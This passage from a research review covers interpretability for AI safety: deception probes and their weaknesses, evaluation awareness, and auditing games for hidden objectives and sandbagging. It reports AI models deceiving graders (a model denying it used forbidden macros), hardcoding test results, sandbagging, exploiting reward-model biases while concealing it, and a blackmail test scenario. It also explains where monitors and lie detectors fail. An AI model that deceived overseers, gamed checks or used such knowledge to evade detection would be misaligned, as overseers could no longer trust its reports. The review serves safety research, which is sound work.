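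Neither argument explains how part of a layer can have a large effect when the whole layer has none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the GPT-2 case, the part's effect is 46.7% and the whole layer's is roughly −8%, so the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55%.

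Standard DAS training favours such directions because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one test on film reviews, patching a learned direction moved a small model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

This matters for localisation because DAS often showed an effect at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training. A direction with a larger effect than this patch may be useful for controlling the model, but the larger effect is not evidence that the direction represents the variable more accurately.

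### When any algorithm fits

DAS rotates the space of activations before swapping values, and a rotation is a linear operation. Networks may also store information in ways that no rotation can separate, so researchers have a reason to try more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task can then be fitted to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes the following:

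- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

An activation that differs for every input uniquely identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's variable from the activation, then select an activation that leads to the required output. The map does the calculation, so the network need not contain the variable in any meaningful sense.

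The researchers tested this on the indirect-object task with the Pythia language models. The single variable in their algorithm records whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the sentence. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a separate test with names not seen in training, accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised its examples.

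Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose at roughly the same rate as the model's ability to do the task. This is a practical reason to prefer them. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn it into a formal justification, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. A similar dispute about how complex a probe should be was never resolved.

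The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compares pairs of items, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but much less clearly in the third. Non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly at every layer.

A simple safeguard, already used with heat maps, is to run the same method on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

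### Does uniqueness matter?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If it predicts what a model will do and lets people control the model, a rival explanation that does the same doesn't make it less useful. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly on these grounds. Physics offers a good precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

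The precedent helps only if the rival explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters. The two explanations of the refusing model, toxicity and the name of a group, can make the same predictions across a whole test set but different ones for the next harmless question. Joshi and colleagues make the general objection that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. They point to edits that changed a model's answer to one question but not to a paraphrase of it.

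Rival explanations of a model can agree about every output and still predict different results from an intervention. For example, disabling a circuit may change nothing if a second circuit performs the same function, but an explanation that includes only the first circuit would predict a change.

Researchers have proposed stricter criteria to reduce the number of explanations that survive. Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough, since this did not single one out in the XOR networks, and an extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues turn instead to the full theory of causal abstraction, from which interchange accuracy derives. That theory requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and give causal grounds for leaving out any component.

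The remedy also depends on why several explanations fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. For probes, attribution scores and SAEs, the problem is mainly too little evidence to choose between explanations, and limiting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. For circuit discovery and patching, the problem is mainly redundancy, since several mechanisms in the network can each produce the behaviour. More targeted interventions are the better remedy in that case because they can show what each mechanism does when the others are disabled.

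Another proposal is to require an explanation to pass several tests with different weaknesses, as neuroscientists do. The disputes over DAS suggest three possible tests. A direction that supposedly represents toxicity should fit the trained model much better than a copy with random weights, and it should still work on requests unlike those used to find it. Researchers should also compare its effect with that of patching the whole activation. None of these tests guarantees a unique explanation, but an explanation that fits by accident is less likely to pass them all.

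### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence with Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle one covers the effects of interventions, and the top one covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The table applies this mainly to refusal.

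| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusals. | Refusal can be read from this layer. | The layer computes refusal. |
| A label predicts when a feature will be active on new text. | The label separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. | The feature plays the role in the model that the label suggests. |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. | Intervening here affects refusals under the tested conditions. | This is the only mechanism, or the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. |
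| Steering along a direction makes refusals more or less likely. | The direction can be used to control refusals. | The model itself uses this direction as its variable for refusal. |
| In one run where a jailbreak succeeded, a specific change would have produced a refusal. | The change would have worked in that run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Stronger claims need more evidence. For the claim about steering, Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the direction also works on other kinds of input, that its effects are specific to refusal, and ideally that it combines with the model's other computations as an algorithm predicts.

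A survey of 50 interpretability papers compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Researchers may use these words out of habit without intending the stronger meaning, so the survey does not show that half of the findings are wrong. But an auditor should check which experiment lies behind a phrase like "the refusal circuit" before relying on it.

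## Detecting deception

A deception alarm only has to flag outputs that deserve a closer look. Saying that a model intended to deceive someone is a stronger claim, because it depends on what the model represented as true and why its output differed. In the rigged-calculator case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 as a tool's result when the tool had returned 492. An alarm should flag this false report, but the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to mislead the user.

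*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The strong hope requires identification, because the detector's score has to represent the belief itself.

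Lying is also different from deceiving. Most benchmarks count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, but an actor on stage knowingly says false things without trying to deceive the audience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

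### A probe trained on two instructions

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a linear probe that many later studies have tested. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its training:

1. The language model receives an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
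2. In both cases the researchers write the same true statement into the model's answer, such as the fact that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
3. They save the activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still turn out true or false.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict which instruction the model received.

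The researchers then tested the probe in situations that give a model a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has used a forbidden tip, and its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in settings like these. With a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the reported detection rate was at least 96%.

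Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that rate only by repeating an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers, which gave short answers very little weight. When they set the threshold from whole-answer scores instead, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

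### What the probe responds to

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. But the instructions also involve role-play, and the original probe often flagged harmless fiction.

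The probe also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive in a test where the model played a spokesperson who had to protect Boeing's reputation. An airline executive asked whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may count the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On a set of questions that includes many such roles, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

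A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same questions. Picking the best of 16 specialised probes for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721. The researchers recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

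von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the correlates that mislead such probes. They had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the ordinary assistant. A probe can separate these answers by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both answers followed the character's prompt.

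They also built tests that each put truth in conflict with one suspected correlate. In the compliance test, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

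| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

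The Goldowsky-Dill probe did worse than chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes in the study tended to rate the obedient false answer as more truthful. The eighth scored high on that test but rated false answers above true ones on others. The new probe's training data includes questions with an order to answer wrongly, so the probe could not learn to detect obedience instead of truth.

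Its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove those correlates. The result with the character prompts is better evidence, but other correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on every single-correlate test, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. These tests also cover only falsehood, and a model that plays a flat-earther may not intend to deceive anyone.

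### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the relevant belief is about, and that detectors that work on one type often fail on another. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets.

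In the hardest dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect these lies, because the words are the same when the model really doesn't know. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. A similar probe at a deeper layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

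Almost all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every such denial, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916 for the Llama model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest.

To separate lies from honest denials in the same words, the researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents knowledge instead of dishonesty. They had an AI assistant write 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer. They then put the same denial after each question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials on two models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. This detector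 works by identifying whether the model has the answer, which is simpler than identifying a lie. However, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies on any model.

Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. In a related dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous multiple-choice question correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when the request looks dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check which answers were correct. It disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. The checker makes mistakes too, but any errors in the answer key make a detector's score less reliable.

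### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms that deny a belief revealed in their written reasoning. One writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. When asked about the user's gender, it answers that it has no information. The researchers discarded any run in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

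The scores here are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.50. The Goldowsky-Dill method scored 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which uses the pattern in a model's replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A language model that read the tested models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the test included only runs where that reasoning revealed what the model believed.

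Training explains only part of the failure. The Goldowsky-Dill method also scored 0.50 when an untrained model had instructions to hide the user's gender, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with those instructions, which suggests that training weakened the signal this probe uses. None of these models had learned to evade a detector, and models that had would probably be harder to catch.

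Encouragingly, across 31 open models instructed to lie, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues still conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach, but they consider the weak hope plausible.

### Whether there is a belief to detect

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann object that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may not track what a model believes. The labels record what is true, and in a list of simple facts many other properties correlate with truth. For example, true statements may be more familiar or more widely accepted.

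Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early truth probe misclassified negated versions of statements from its own training data, as Natarajan and colleagues recount. A probe that mainly recognises familiar pairs of names might score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Researchers can add negations to the training data, as von Klinski and colleagues did, but this rules out only one alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy.

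The objection would be more serious still if language models had no stable beliefs at all. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers some evidence against this, because larger models more often give consistent answers when researchers test the same belief in several ways. Smith and colleagues also accept talk of beliefs wherever it helps to predict behaviour. They doubt, however, that researchers can label a model's beliefs reliably enough to test a deception detector, and they give several examples:

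- A prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Its answer included stage directions about its posture and its expression, as in a piece of fiction, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.
- Gemini models that received a prompt saying they were Qwen, a different AI model, usually kept to that identity under questioning. The prompt may have changed the belief instead of causing a lie.
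- Gemma 3 27B had to answer a question about viruses with a single letter, after the user said that a correct answer would help to make a weapon. It often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which is an odd way to deceive someone.

Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. A researcher could test whether it is trying to fool its owner by having the owner look sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach.

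Researchers could avoid some of these problems by detecting known falsehoods instead of intent, by relying on a model's written reasoning, or by training a known belief into a model. Smith and colleagues consider all three useful but insufficient. Researchers using a falsehood detector, for example, would still need to know what the model believes, and future models may deceive without writing down their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets may contain mainly the lies that are easiest to detect.

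### Flagging an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not need labels for deception. It records how a model normally produces a certain kind of output and flags any output produced in an unusual way. For a model that uses a calculator, researchers could collect many runs in which it correctly reports the calculator's result and measure how much the reported number depends on that result. A run in which the number came from somewhere else would stand out.

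A common measure of how unusual an activation h is uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations from normal runs:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

With a single measurement, d is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose the tool's result normally accounts for 90% of the evidence for the reported number, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A run in which it accounts for 40% then has d = 10.

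This is localisation without identification, because the alarm shows that the answer took an unusual route but not what the route means. A model that misreports the result to mislead the user could trigger the alarm, but so could one that notices a faulty tool and openly corrects its output. The method can also miss deception that was common in the reference runs, because such deception would look normal.

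Researchers can estimate the rate of false alarms from ordinary runs alone. Suppose the detector catches all 100 deceptive runs in a million and flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,100 alarms, of which only 100 are real. A probe with the same error rates would raise as many false alarms, but a high score on a deception probe gives the reviewer something specific to look for. The detection rate is harder to establish because researchers lack confirmed cases of strategic deception to test any detector on.

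### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Judging a model's intent also requires knowing what situation it thinks it is in. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do in real use. Researchers usually notice this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, only when the model mentions it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which turn activations into text, to look for suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer was going to retire it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him or mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

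For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's response. The transcript counted as aware if a language model judged that even one description referred to a test. Nobody can observe how strongly the model really suspected one, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion:

- They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts from real use. Two of 50 coding transcripts from real use counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The share was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.
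- They steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested. On all six evaluations in this experiment, the share rose or fell as expected.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The share fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The noise floor is uncertain. With two cases in 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% may not differ from real use. The consistent direction of the changes is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

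Researchers can't calibrate the measure, because they would need transcripts for which they already know how strongly the model suspected a test. A share of 20% doesn't mean the model thought a test was 20% likely. The figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If the procedure wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, independently, it would flag 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions and 18% of those with 200.

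The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

### The rigged calculator

In the calculator case, the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 had a system prompt instructing it to report results accurately and stating that the user could not see the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the run with an NLA and an attribution graph. The order of events matters in judging whether the model was deceptive.

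| Moment | NLA descriptions | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sum | They suggest that the model has already worked out 491. | Features for numbers ending in 91 are active. |
| Reading the tool's result | They don't mention deception. | A feature for numbers ending in 92 is active. |
| Writing the answer | At the answer token, they refer to deception and to something incorrect. | The model attends to both numbers, but more strongly to its own earlier answer. |

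The descriptions mention deception only at the answer token, and the graph suggests a simpler explanation than a planned lie, in which the model's own answer outcompeted the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for "deception" might conclude that the model had planned to lie. Mentions of deception while the model was reading the tool's result, before it had produced an answer, would be much stronger evidence of a plan.

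The behaviour of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, looks more planned during one training run. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that run a set of commands). It used one anyway and put a line at the top of its script stating that it had not. In the NLA's descriptions, this line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

The calculator evidence doesn't rule out an intent to deceive. An NLA can miss a thought, as it did on the blackmail test, so finding no earlier references to deception is only weak evidence that the model had no plan to deceive. The graph shows why the model gave 491, but not why it didn't mention that the tool had returned a different result. As with the dog and its owner, a researcher could change what the other party knows, in this case by telling the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then pointed out the discrepancy,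 its earlier silence would look more like an attempt to mislead. If it still reported 491 without comment, a habit of trusting its own arithmetic would be the more likely explanation.

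## Auditing a model for hidden objectives

A deception detector helps an auditor who already suspects deception. An auditor checking a new model for hidden objectives doesn't know which concept to train a probe for and may never have seen the model do anything wrong, so the audit has to begin with a search for something to test.

### The auditing game

If an audit finds no hidden objective, either the model doesn't have one or the auditors missed it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed auditing games to measure how much auditors miss. One team trains a model with a known flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

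In the first game, the flawed model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits reward models. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If it overrates some kind of answer, a chatbot can learn to give that kind of answer whether or not it helps anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training:

1. The model read documents about an invented study by researchers at Oxford. The study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
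2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor might notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes and avoids sending people to a doctor. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model does both because it does whatever it believes reward models favour.

Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). SAEs were one of several techniques used, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams found the objective by inspecting active features. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success relied crucially on access to the training data. This access made the task easier, because some of the documents described the biases outright.

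People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) tested AI agents on the same game, since they can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on other models.

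Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But the agents failed when their SAE was trained on data that left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

### An audit without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original paper, as the auditor. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general data that did not include the invented study. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the study. A developer auditing its own model could also start the NLA as a copy of that model.

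In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, saw the model add chocolate, and read NLA descriptions of activations across the response. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that introduces the assistant's answer.

Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in either case. Agents that used it cited features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connects them, so the auditor could still have to work out the objective even if every label was right.

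The NLA's advantage was narrow. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found, and it did not help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly searched the second stage because they expected the flaw to come from there.

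The scoring also changed between the two versions of the game. The researchers thought the earlier rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. That seems fair, but it makes the results harder to compare with the earlier ones.

### Reading at the right layer

The NLA succeeded partly because the researchers knew which layer to read. They trained it just before the middle of the model, at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that often included individual biases but never reward models. An auditor with only an NLA from the later layer would have a list of odd preferences, and nothing in the descriptions would suggest that an earlier layer held the explanation.

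In a real audit, auditors don't know in advance which layer to read. A standard NLA reads only one layer, so each layer needs its own NLA. The reinforcement-learning stage for an NLA on the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, so this stage would take 15 days for ten layers on the same hardware.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extend NLAs to use activations from several layers and token positions. Together with changes that reduce false claims and handle long transcripts, this improved the NLAs' results on auditing tasks, such as revealing knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. They also found that every score improves at first, but long training can hurt performance on some of these tasks. An NLA that misses a concept may therefore be reading the wrong layer or may have been trained for too long.

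### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one flawed model gives little evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, by a milder or a stricter method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

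The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the implanted behaviour. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
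| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts from the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, another language model writes a varied set of prompts and the tool runs them all. Without this step, the same techniques were no better than chatting with the model.

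White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

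An SAE made a large difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one of them, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because seeing features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either of two black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces useful evidence but the agent does no better. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. For example, it never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent, as when steering a model towards honesty produced confessions to faults it didn't have.

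The agent could also fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for the format of competitive-programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The feature labels identified the topic, but the agent still had to guess how the model behaved on those problems. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may do better.

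### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually keep a copy of the model from before its latest round of training, which gives an audit another place to start. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At the middle layer, they calculate an average difference for each of the first five token positions j:

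δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

They interpret this difference in two main ways. They steer the fine-tuned model with it and read the output, or they insert it into a prompt with a pattern of repeated tokens and see which tokens the model predicts.

They tried this on a student model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning on lists of numbers. The difference produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering with it put "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista. An agent given these results identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

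Across 33 model organisms, an agent that had the activation differences and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the differences could ask 50 questions and succeeded in 39%. The standard for success was low. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, for example, naming the topic was enough. The agent with the differences gave detailed and accurate answers for 30% of the organisms, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

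The method works because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme. The model can predict them better by representing that theme constantly, so traces of it appear even on unrelated text. Chat training, which covers many themes, left little or no trace. The method therefore suits an auditor who suspects somebody has fine-tuned a model for a narrow purpose, but it may not reveal an objective that developed during broad training.

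### Telling flawed models from harmless ones

In the games described so far, every model had something hidden for auditors to find. In practice, an auditor can also wrongly accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for this error in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by mixing models that deliberately underperformed on some tests with harmless models, some of which had odd behaviours that could arouse suspicion.

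In the main game, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on five models and classified only one correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Deception probes gave the right signal for one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought the sandbagging models back to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement after training did not prove sandbagging. With one team of auditors and so few models, the study can't give reliable error rates.

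Auditors did better when the flawed models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

An auditor who finds a strange behaviour has to explain it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do if the prompt changed.

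In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. The parameter names had misled it, since it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

An AI investigator ran thousands of experiments like this, mostly on real conversations. Another model, the predictor, then received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs it could consult a tool up to five times. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors on edits to Gemma's prompts.

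| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With an NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With an SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

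The tools' outputs almost always included both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but left out the connection between them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included this causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to identify which part of the prompt the behaviour depended on, which is a question of localisation, while the tools mostly described what the activations represented.

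A description can also suggest the wrong cause. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one.

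The study excluded steering and patching because changing a model's internals comes close to running the experiment itself. Its negative result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. An auditor who can edit the prompt should do so anyway, since a full investigation cost about $1–2.

Karvonen and colleagues also question whether an auditor needs an NLA to think of explanations for a known behaviour. They took four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause, including the rigged calculator, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the cause was among each model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An NLA may still be useful for scanning many transcripts when nobody has noticed a problem.

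### From implanted flaws to natural ones

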